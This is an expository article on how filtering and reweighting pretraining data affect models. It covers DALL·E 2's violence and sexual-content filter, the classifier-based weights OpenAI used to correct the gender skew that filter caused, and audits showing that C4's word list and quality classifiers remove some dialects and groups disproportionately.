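# Filtering or Reweighting Pretraining Data: Effects on Model Behaviour

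## How a pretraining corpus is composed: removing, weighting and adding text

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage in building a large language model. A developer gathers a collection of text, called the corpus, and trains a neural network to predict each token in it from the tokens before. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Held notes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026) that recent models whose weights anyone can download were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Image generators go through a similar stage on captioned pictures.

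A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read, but developers have to decide what goes into it. They can leave documents out (filtering), use some more often than others (reweighting, or upsampling when they use a document more), or add text, including synthetic documents that another model writes for the purpose. These choices affect what the finished model knows. They may also affect its biases, how readily it produces abuse or dangerous instructions, and how it behaves as an assistant.

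Practice has swung back and forth between heavy and light filtering. The pseudonymous commentator roon (2022) recalled that researchers once wanted every data point pristine, but had since taken to training on "barely filtered, mostly unedited scrapes of the internet". In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 baseline experiments on training sets and concluded that filtering with a model was key to assembling a good one.

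### From predicting text to answering questions

At each training step, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows, so the loss is large when that probability is low. An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss slightly smaller. Over many steps, the predicted probabilities move towards the frequencies in the text.

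Changing the mix of a corpus can change a model's predictions even if the text of every page stays the same. Suppose a corpus holds botany pages, where "a tomato is a" continues with "fruit" 90% of the time, and cookery pages, where it does so 10% of the time. If the phrase comes equally often from both, the prediction with the lowest loss gives "fruit" a probability of 50%. If cookery pages supply 80% of the occurrences, that probability falls to 26%. More context, such as a list of ingredients, would help identify the kind of page. But a bare question from a user supplies little context, so the prediction reflects the proportions of the corpus.

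Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on example conversations, then with rewards or with preferences between pairs of answers. Fine-tuning is the more general term for further training of a finished model on a small dataset.

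Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) use it for any phase between the two. Midtraining typically uses less text than pretraining, and the text is more specialised (code, mathematics, instructions) but still mixed with general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, or less than 2% as many.

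Even if post-training decides how the assistant behaves, the pretraining mix may matter for more than knowledge because it shapes the personas, or characters, that a model can take on when it writes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) concludes that if post-training builds the assistant out of fragments of many speakers, the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain, including ones nobody intended.

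There is some evidence for part of this hypothesis. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at 17 points during pretraining. They prompted it to write as a cruel character and as a harmless one, averaged the internal activations for each, and took the difference. This difference is a direction in the model's activations, and adding it back in while the model writes pushes the model towards cruelty. A usable direction of this kind existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still steered the model after all its post-training. Later training had therefore not erased the early representation, although preference training weakened the effect of the directions for cruelty and flattery. But a model needs some representation of cruelty to follow a novel,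 so the persistence of that representation doesn't show that a habit of cruelty persists too. Developers can also make post-training heavier, which might overwhelm whatever inclinations the base model had.

### One formula for all the choices

Let $p(x)$ be the natural frequency of a document $x$, meaning its share of everything the developer collected. Give each document a weight $w(x)$ of zero or more. Training then samples the document with probability

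$$q(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{y} w(y)\,p(y)}$$

where the sum underneath runs over all documents and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Filtering gives each document a weight of 0 or 1, while reweighting keeps every weight above 0. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, define reweighting more generally, allowing any distribution over the documents. Selection is then the special case that gives the kept documents equal probability and the rest zero. A developer can apply a weight by sampling a document more often or by multiplying its loss, and on average both methods move the parameters in the same direction.

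Adding text changes $p$ instead. If synthetic documents with their own distribution $s(x)$ make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the enlarged collection, the natural frequency becomes $(1-\lambda)\,p(x) + \lambda\,s(x)$, so documents that previously had zero probability can now appear. Labelling is a variant in which the developer keeps a document but puts a tag, such as a quality grade, in front of it. This replaces the original document with a slightly different one. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that labelling worked better on mathematical text than keeping only the top-grade documents, apparently because the model overfitted once those documents ran out.

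Developers usually weight whole sources or topics rather than setting billions of document weights by hand. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the common recipes. Proportional sampling, a frequent default, leaves all weights at 1. Temperature sampling raises each source's share to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so that small sources count for more as $T$ grows. Developers more often filter documents one at a time, using simple rules or a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document by its similarity to a reference set someone judged good. Neither method can replace the other, because a weight on a whole source cannot single out one bad page within it and a filter cannot make a source count double.

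A developer might have 80 billion tokens of general web pages, 15 billion of reference works and 5 billion of forum posts it distrusts. Doubling the weight of the reference works and dropping the forum posts gives 80 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 110 billion weighted tokens. Keeping the forum posts at a fifth of their natural rate instead gives 111 billion.

| Source | Tokens | All weights 1 | Weights 1, 2, 0 | Weights 1, 2, 0.2 |
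|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 80 billion | 80% | 73% | 72% |
| Reference works | 15 billion | 15% | 27% | 27% |
| Forum posts | 5 billion | 5% | 0% | 1% |

The last two columns look almost the same. Shares must sum to 100%, so one source's share can't change without changing another's. Dropping only the forum would raise the share of web pages from 80% to 84%, which would also give more weight to any slant they have.

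### Why zero is different from a small weight

Removing text differs in kind from giving it a low weight, because the formula multiplies by the weight and no multiplier can restore a zero. If a later developer thinks the forum posts should have had their natural share, they can multiply a weight of 0.2 by five. If the posts were removed, someone would have to collect them again, assuming anyone kept a record of what the filter removed.

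The same holds within one long training run. At a share of about 1%, a run of 1,110 billion tokens draws 10 billion from the forum, so it goes through the forum's 5 billion tokens twice. If the share is zero, the posts never contribute to a parameter update, however long the run is.

Giving text a small weight can have nearly the same effect on the finished model as removing it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall each person's birth city, employer and other details. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up a quarter of the mix or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, recall stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000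 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and the loss falls fastest when that capacity goes to the text that reduces it most. Below some share of the corpus, the biographies reduce the loss too little to be learned. That threshold drops as models grow, so these percentages can't be applied directly to a large model. Still, a model may learn nothing from a source that a developer keeps at 1% "to be safe", though a larger model trained on the same corpus could learn it.

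A model can still learn what a document says when that document is given zero weight, because the same facts may appear in many other documents and because models generalise. *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a blog post about racist text, points out that a user can still ask a filtered model for an essay defending a racist thesis, and how well the model does will depend on what it can piece together from related material.

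A developer can also change the weights partway through training, so timing matters too. In experiments with code, Liu and colleagues found that high weights worked well when the code was introduced early, but that low weights were needed when it was introduced late. They infer that after a certain point in training, extra weight cannot make up for a late start. Their models had at most a billion parameters, so this is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, a developer who leaves a subject out of pretraining and restores it in midtraining will not get the same model as if they had included it from the start.

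### What almost everyone removes, and what they argue about

No large corpus in ordinary use is completely unfiltered. Li and colleagues call their pool of 240 trillion web tokens unfiltered, but they built it for others to filter. Developers routinely remove duplicates and spam. They also try to remove the answers to benchmarks, the standard tests for models, because a model that has memorised the answers gets a meaningless score. The pipelines for Olmo 3 and for Marin, the open project Held describes, both remove duplicates before any weighting begins.

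Even routine steps involve judgement. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied a standard English-language filter to a sample of the web and kept 28.2% of the tokens. Such a filter largely determines which languages the model will handle well. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on how they set up the filtering model.

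So the dispute is over what developers should remove beyond duplicates and spam, and who should decide. In its simplest form, which *Filtering vs finetuning* set out in 2021, the choice is whether to remove racist documents or keep them as knowledge and teach the model how to behave afterwards. There have been many more arguments since then, but most depend on a few claims that experiments can at least partly test.

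People who favour a broad corpus, with weights rather than removals, argue that:

- Filters remove more than they aim at, because they go by surface signs; Xu and colleagues cite a test in which rephrasing documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed one quality classifier's decision on about 7% of them.
- A model has to know bad text in order to recognise it, whether in a user's message or in its own drafts.
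- Volume and variety help even when much of the text is poor, and in small-scale tests by Mohri and colleagues the raw web sample eventually gave a lower loss than any of five filtered versions.
- Selection gives the selector an influence over the model that its users are unlikely to notice.

People who favour a curated subset, a corpus of only those documents that a person or a classifier chose to admit, argue that:

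- What a model never learned is hard for anyone to elicit from it, which is the thinking behind EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* and similar work at Anthropic on weapons-related text.
- Later training does not fully overwrite early habits, a premise from which *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) argues for filtering a corpus over and over.
- Compute is limited, and Mohri and colleagues themselves expect the whole raw web to overtake a filtered version only at around 10³⁰ operations, some two thousand times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs.
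- An open corpus is open to anyone who publishes, including people who publish in order to change what models do.

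## DALL·E 2: a filter that skewed the images, and weights that corrected it

OpenAI presented DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written prompts, in April 2022 and at first limited access to a closed group of testers, according to The Decoder's 2022 article *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*. The model had been trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before releasing it more widely, OpenAI wanted to stop it from producing graphic violence and sexual images, so it filtered the training data, among other measures. In a 2022 post, OpenAI explained that the filter had unexpectedly changed which people the model drew, and described a way of reweighting the remaining images to reduce this effect.

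### What the filter removed

OpenAI trained one classifier for violent images and one for sexual images, starting from a written specification and a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then improved the classifiers in rounds by choosing more images for people to label. In some rounds, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged, with its threshold set to catch nearly all the images in its category along with many harmless ones. This reduced false positives, but it couldn't uncover the violent or sexual images that the classifier was missing. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different splits of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual images they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled data for similar-looking images.

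For the final pass, OpenAI preferred false alarms to misses, because teaching a model something new later through fine-tuning is much easier than making it forget something. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate the company's content policy. That trade-off makes sense if only gore and pornography are at stake, but false alarms also change the mix of the remaining data if they are more common for some subjects than for others.

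To check the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, DALL·E 2's direct predecessor, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. As intended, the filtered model generally produced less explicit content when asked for it. But its images for the prompt "military protest" also almost never showed guns, according to an OpenAI figure caption reproduced in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model already produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images of men almost exclusively.

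### Why women became rarer

The filter used only the images, so the captions provided a separate measure of its effect. OpenAI counted a few words in the captions before and after filtering, and found that the frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suggested two possible causes. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of women, even if the dataset held about as many women as men. Or the classifiers may have been biased, through their implementation or the definition of the categories, and wrongly flagged harmless images of women too often. The caption counts fit both explanations. Comparing how often the classifiers wrongly flagged images of women and of men would help to separate the two, but OpenAI published no such comparison. The difference matters because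 a better classifier would fix only the second problem.

The caption counts also don't fully explain the CEO pictures. Together, they mean that the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%. If women had made up 30% of the CEOs, a uniform cut of that size would leave them at about 28%, far from "almost exclusively" men. Perhaps the filter removed a larger share of pictures of women in business settings, or perhaps the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data, as image generators sometimes do. OpenAI gave no count of the CEO pictures, so it is hard to know how large the effect was.

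The amount of data a filter removes is a poor predictor of side effects like these. In the same project, OpenAI removed near-duplicate images, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the remaining data.

### Turning a classifier's estimate into a weight

OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining image counted in training. It illustrates this with a dataset of half cats and half dogs, where the filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Of 100 photos of each animal, 25 dogs and 50 cats remain, so a model would learn to generate twice as many cats as dogs. Multiplying the training loss on every dog photo by 2 makes the 25 dogs count as 50.

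A real dataset has no such tidy labels, and nobody knows in advance which subjects the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier. It drew images in equal numbers from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset, and the classifier had to estimate which of the two each image came from. The weight of a kept image $x$ is then

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

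where the lower-case $p$ is the image's frequency in each dataset. The second equality follows from Bayes' rule, because the classifier saw equal numbers from both. If it gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4: images like this are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. Multiplying the filtered frequency by this weight cancels it and leaves the unfiltered frequency.

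The formula matches the hand calculation for the cats and dogs. A classifier given only the species would assign the dogs a probability of 0.6 and the cats about 0.43.

| | Original share | Share after the filter | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 50% | 33% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Cats | 50% | 67% | 0.75 | 50% |

Each dog image gets twice the weight of each cat image, and the weights average 1 over the filtered data, so the total loss stays on the same scale.

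OpenAI adapted this method from *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019). The original method was meant for developers with a large, convenient but skewed dataset and a small, carefully collected one. A classifier compared the two, and the weights made the large dataset more like the small one. In tests on photographs of celebrities' faces, this reduced bias by up to about 35% on average compared with simpler methods. OpenAI used the unfiltered web images in place of the carefully collected set.

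### Why the classifier had to be weak

OpenAI deliberately used a crude classifier for the weights. It took a small version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and trained only a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of the features CLIP computes for an image. OpenAI worried that a more powerful classifier might learn the exact rule the filter applied.

If the classifier recognised every image the filter removes, the correction would disappear. Suppose the filter keeps 95% of the dataset. Each kept image's share of the filtered data is then 1/0.95 times its share of the unfiltered data, so the classifier would give every kept image the same weight, 0.95, which has no corrective effect. (The removed images would get an infinite weight, but they aren't in the filtered data.) A classifier that could not tell the datasets apart at all would be equally useless, because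 it would output 0.5 for every image and give each a weight of 1. A useful classifier falls between these extremes. It can recognise a woman or a dog but can't tell whether the filter would have removed that particular picture.

Choi and colleagues did not need a weak classifier, because in their analysis the best possible classifier gives the right weights. They assume that the two datasets contain the same kinds of pictures of each group and differ only in how many of each group they hold. A content filter breaks that assumption, because the pictures of women that it removes differ from the ones it keeps. Choi and colleagues also recommend checking that the classifier is calibrated, so that about 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 come from the reference set, but they say that passing this check is necessary, not sufficient. A classifier that had learned OpenAI's filter perfectly would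 pass the check, but its weights would not correct any of the skew.

GLIDE and DALL·E 2 are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images at many noise levels. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) later showed in a two-dimensional toy example that a classifier comparing two datasets without added noise tends to be overconfident, and argued that the errors in its weights carry over into the model. Adding noise makes the datasets overlap more, which improves the estimates. Letting the weight vary with the noise level cut the total estimation error to 39% of the error with a fixed weight, and a method built on such weights also beat fixed weights on four standard image datasets. Noise hides fine detail, so adding it may have some of the same effect as using a crude classifier, as OpenAI did.

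### How well the weights worked

After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had already found. OpenAI also repeated the caption count, this time counting each word in proportion to its image's weight. The reduction for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the reduction for "man" went from 6% to –1%, so "man" was now slightly more frequent than in the original data. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved back towards their original frequencies.

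The caption figures describe the weighted dataset, not the images the model generates, and OpenAI called them a proxy. They are still decent evidence, because the classifier used only the images, so nothing guaranteed that the weights would correct the caption figures too.

Reweighting has limits that a better classifier wouldn't remove. It can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed entirely, so it works only if the filtered data still contains some of everything in the unfiltered data. Choi and colleagues state this assumption as the two datasets sharing "the same support". If a filter leaves only a handful of pictures of guns, the model trains on the same few over and over. It could then learn to reproduce them, because a large weight acts much like extra copies, and OpenAI found that earlier models reproduced training images that had many near-copies in the data.

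The weights restore the original dataset's proportions, including any biases in them. OpenAI said it aimed to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, and treated the original dataset's biases as a separate problem. The unfiltered model already generated mostly male CEOs. OpenAI's risk document for DALL·E 2 showed gender and racial bias in pictures of lawyers and flight attendants, according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

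Unfiltered web images can be a poor standard to return to. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict. For a long list of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers also calculated how often the images captioned with each word showed women. A linear fit on those shares predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP models and in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a developer who restores the original proportions will also restore much of the original bias.

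### DALL·E 3 loosened the filter

For its next image model, OpenAI changed the filter itself. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for important sub-categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and, according to OpenAI, reduced the model's bias against generating women, though the company did not publish figures for the improvement. The change makes sense after DALL·E 2, because a narrower filter leaves less skew for weights to correct. OpenAI also had safeguards besides the filter, including a classifier that checks finished images for sexual content.

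Looser filtering did not make the output representative. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked White, female and young, a pattern that OpenAI said resembled DALL·E 2's. A model can evidently draw too many women in general and still draw CEOs as men. OpenAI addressed the skew after training by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe more varied people. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes when the user had not asked for any. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) summarises studies in which image generators still portray CEOs and engineers mostly as men.

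### Narrow and broad filters in later image models

More recent experiments support the case for narrow filters, at least on image quality. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Removing all the images that a safety classifier flagged, 1.2% of the original 8 million, cut unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6% on a set of mostly adversarial prompts, with no measurable loss of quality. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. However, the quality scores are averages over many thousands of pictures, so a change like the one OpenAI saw for "a ceo" could easily go unnoticed.

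Filtering can also reduce misuse in practice. Stability AI filtered adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that searches for three terms such as "nude" returned 128 hits for the 2.x models, compared with more than 179,000 for the 1.x models, though some of that gap may reflect differences in how many people used each version. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that filtering out images of children had side effects too, changing what models generated for "woman", "mother" and "playground".

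*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), by Zhe Xu, Donghua Yu and colleagues, describes a much broader filter that made a model worse at drawing legible text. The team applied it to a dataset already checked for sexual content, filtering on properties such as size, brightness, saturation and watermarks, and kept 43% of about 1.2 billion images. A model trained on the result scored 0.12 for drawing legible text, compared with 0.52 without the extra filter, while its score on one general test of following prompts barely changed. None of the rules concerned text. Posters and screenshots may fail such rules more often than photographs do, although the team did not test this and ran each version only once. The team dropped the filter and instead had flaws such as watermarks and blurry faces described in the captions, so that the model could learn what they were.

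### Who a quality filter leaves out

Developers often filter image datasets by how well each caption matches its image, a step unrelated to safety. They score each pair with CLIP and keep the best matches. Hong, Agnew and colleagues audited this step in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), using DataComp, a benchmark for building image-and-caption datasets and the forerunner of DataComp-LM. They applied the standard setting, which keeps the top 30%, to 12.8 million pairs.

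Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" were among the least likely to pass, a pattern that earlier audits also found in filters for web text. English captions passed 48% of the time, while captions in other common languages passed no more than 35% of the time. Among about 11,000 images in which software detected a single face, there were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. A gap of only 3.8 percentage points in pass rates caused this increase. Images of women over 40 passed less often than images of men the same age, but among people under 20, images of female faces passed more often.

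Hong and colleagues used software to guess gender and age, and they caution that the audit doesn't establish why the rates differ. For instance, some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions. The researchers also did not train a model on the filtered data, so the effect on generated pictures is an inference.

OpenAI's weights could in principle correct this skew too. Counting each kept picture of a woman about 1.15 times as much as one of a man would restore the balance in the raw data, where men outnumbered women by 42.1%. Giving men and women equal weight overall would require a factor of 1.64, which comparing the filtered data with the raw data would not produce.

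## C4 and the writers that web-text filters remove

Like image filters, text filters can skew a corpus, and they do so by removing more of some people's writing than of others'. Much of the early evidence concerns C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built to train the T5 language models. Audits in 2021 and 2022 examined C4's list of banned words and the quality classifier used to filter training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Newer tests have found skews in later filters too.

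### How Google cleaned C4

C4 started as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) reported that most of the raw text was menus, error messages and duplicates rather than natural language. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in punctuation, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped pages containing a curly bracket, to remove computer code, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once.

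Another rule dropped every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It contains slurs, but also "sex", which is common in medical and legal writing. Because the rule ignored context and removed whole pages, it would drop a long health guide that used the word once, along with pornography.

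*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version that went through every rule except this one, the banned-word list. The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, cutting the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably in part because a longer page has more chances to contain a banned word.

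### What the word list removed

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed pages and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, religion, law, politics and infant care. The harmless share is therefore below 69%, but the clusters don't give a more exact figure.

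For 22 kinds of identity terms, Dodge and colleagues also calculated how much more often pages containing the term were removed than chance would predict. They did not publish removal rates for these terms, but words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In samples of 50 removed pages per word, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list targets, though with such small samples the true shares could be ten points higher or lower.

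The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used an existing classifier, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest.

However, the classifier makes many mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% figure may therefore partly reflect how filtering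 treated spam and music pages.

The word list also explains little of the dialect's rarity. By the same classifier, African American English makes up 0.07% of the pages in C4, and Deas and colleagues put its share at 0.11% without the list, or about one page in 900.

### How unequal errors shrink a group

We can't tell from removal rates alone whether a filter makes more mistakes with one group, because the groups may differ in how often they use the banned words. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 documents are in a minority dialect, and 2% of each group's documents are offensive. The filter removes all the offensive documents, but it also wrongly removes 2% of the majority's clean documents and 20% of the minority's.

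| | Majority | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 900 | 100 |
| Offensive and removed | 18 | 2 |
| Clean but removed | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| Documents left | 864.4 | 78.4 |
| Share of the filtered corpus | 91.7% | 8.3% |

The minority's share falls from 10% to about 8.3%, even though offensive documents were equally common in both groups before filtering. The filter classifies 96% of all documents correctly, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy would probably be satisfied. But more than nine in ten of the minority documents it removes are clean.

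Developers usually apply several filters in a row. If a second filter made errors at the same rates as the first, and independently of it, the minority's share would drop to 6.9%. Counting each minority document that survives the first filter about 1.2 times would restore the original share at that stage. OpenAI used weights in a similar way for images.

### Whose writing a quality classifier prefers

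OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text with a classifier that scored each document's resemblance to a reference set. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that classifier from OpenAI's description. They trained it on 240 million words of positive examples, drawn equally from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts, and 240 million words of random web text as negative examples. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight and converts the sum into a probability that the document came from the reference set. It was right about 92% of the time on held-out text. A document counts as "high quality" here if its wording resembles the reference set's, regardless of how well it is written.

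To find out whose writing scored well, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high-school newspapers had published between 2010 and 2019. The articles are all roughly the same kind of writing, and each school's ZIP code links them to data on the surrounding area. Articles from larger schools scored higher, as did those from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas.

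Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. The average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, or where the urban share of the population was 14 points higher. But by these estimates, a school in a fully urban county would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county if it also had four times as many pupils, local home values four times as high, and a share of adults with degrees 34 points higher. Even so, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

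Subject matter had a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points.

The classifier's scores matched other measures of quality poorly, so better writing probably doesn't explain why students in richer areas scored higher. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy scored about the same. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

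Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) note in *AboutMe* that OpenAI sampled documents according to their scores. A low-scoring document could therefore still be included, so the filter worked more like reweighting than like C4's word list. They ran ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had written a page about themselves. A classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages gave much higher scores to pages from some occupations. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all pages would retain 43% of game developers' pages.

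Some of Lucy and colleagues' findings suggest that filters do not always favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. Location still mattered for the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed languages and partly because it failed to recognise English text full of foreign names.

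### Harm filters in more recent use

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, AAAI, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and identifies eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. Some developers take only reputable sources such as Wikipedia, or start from pages that Reddit users recommended. Others score text with a quality or toxicity classifier, apply word lists and similar rules, or block whole websites. A few have people help select the text, and some state only that they filtered according to their own safety policy. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mention no strategy. Their developers may have used one, but outsiders have no description of it to audit.

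Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each, from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They detected people's names, looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their results count minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as "post-colonial".

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
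|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

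A group of women lost the most under every word list and toxicity classifier, though the gap for Perspective API is tiny. By these counts, C4's word list would reduce women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The web pages themselves contributed much more to the imbalance. The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, and the one based on Reddit-linked pages would raise women's share to almost 25%.

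Developers probably wanted some of the removals of women, since the occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Other removals look like plain errors, such as those caused by "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list. The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful, and profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

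Quality classifiers were poor safety filters. The Wikipedia-based classifier removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a slightly larger share of the text afterwards. The other classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured who gets written about, and only among people prominent enough for the database, so we can't tell from their results whose writing the filters remove. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters on web text and found that 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to mainstream White English. They selected the pages with the same unreliable dialect classifier, which weakens the result. In a second test on better-sourced material, most filters scored transcripts of real conversations above hip-hop lyrics. Such transcripts are rare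 online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### Changed corpora and changed models

The best argument for filters like C4's is that models trained on unfiltered web text are worse. Raffel and colleagues trained the same model on C4 and on a version without the cleaning rules, and the model trained on the unfiltered version did worst on every task they tried. However, they tested all the rules together, so the banned-word list may not have contributed to the gain. The list did remove some text that few people would want a model to imitate. Deas and colleagues' annotators found inappropriate or stereotyped text less often among the dialect pages in C4 than among those in the version without the list, though they often disagreed about individual pages.

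Keeping more text in a dialect may not serve its speakers well either. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 pages containing features of African American English were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect.

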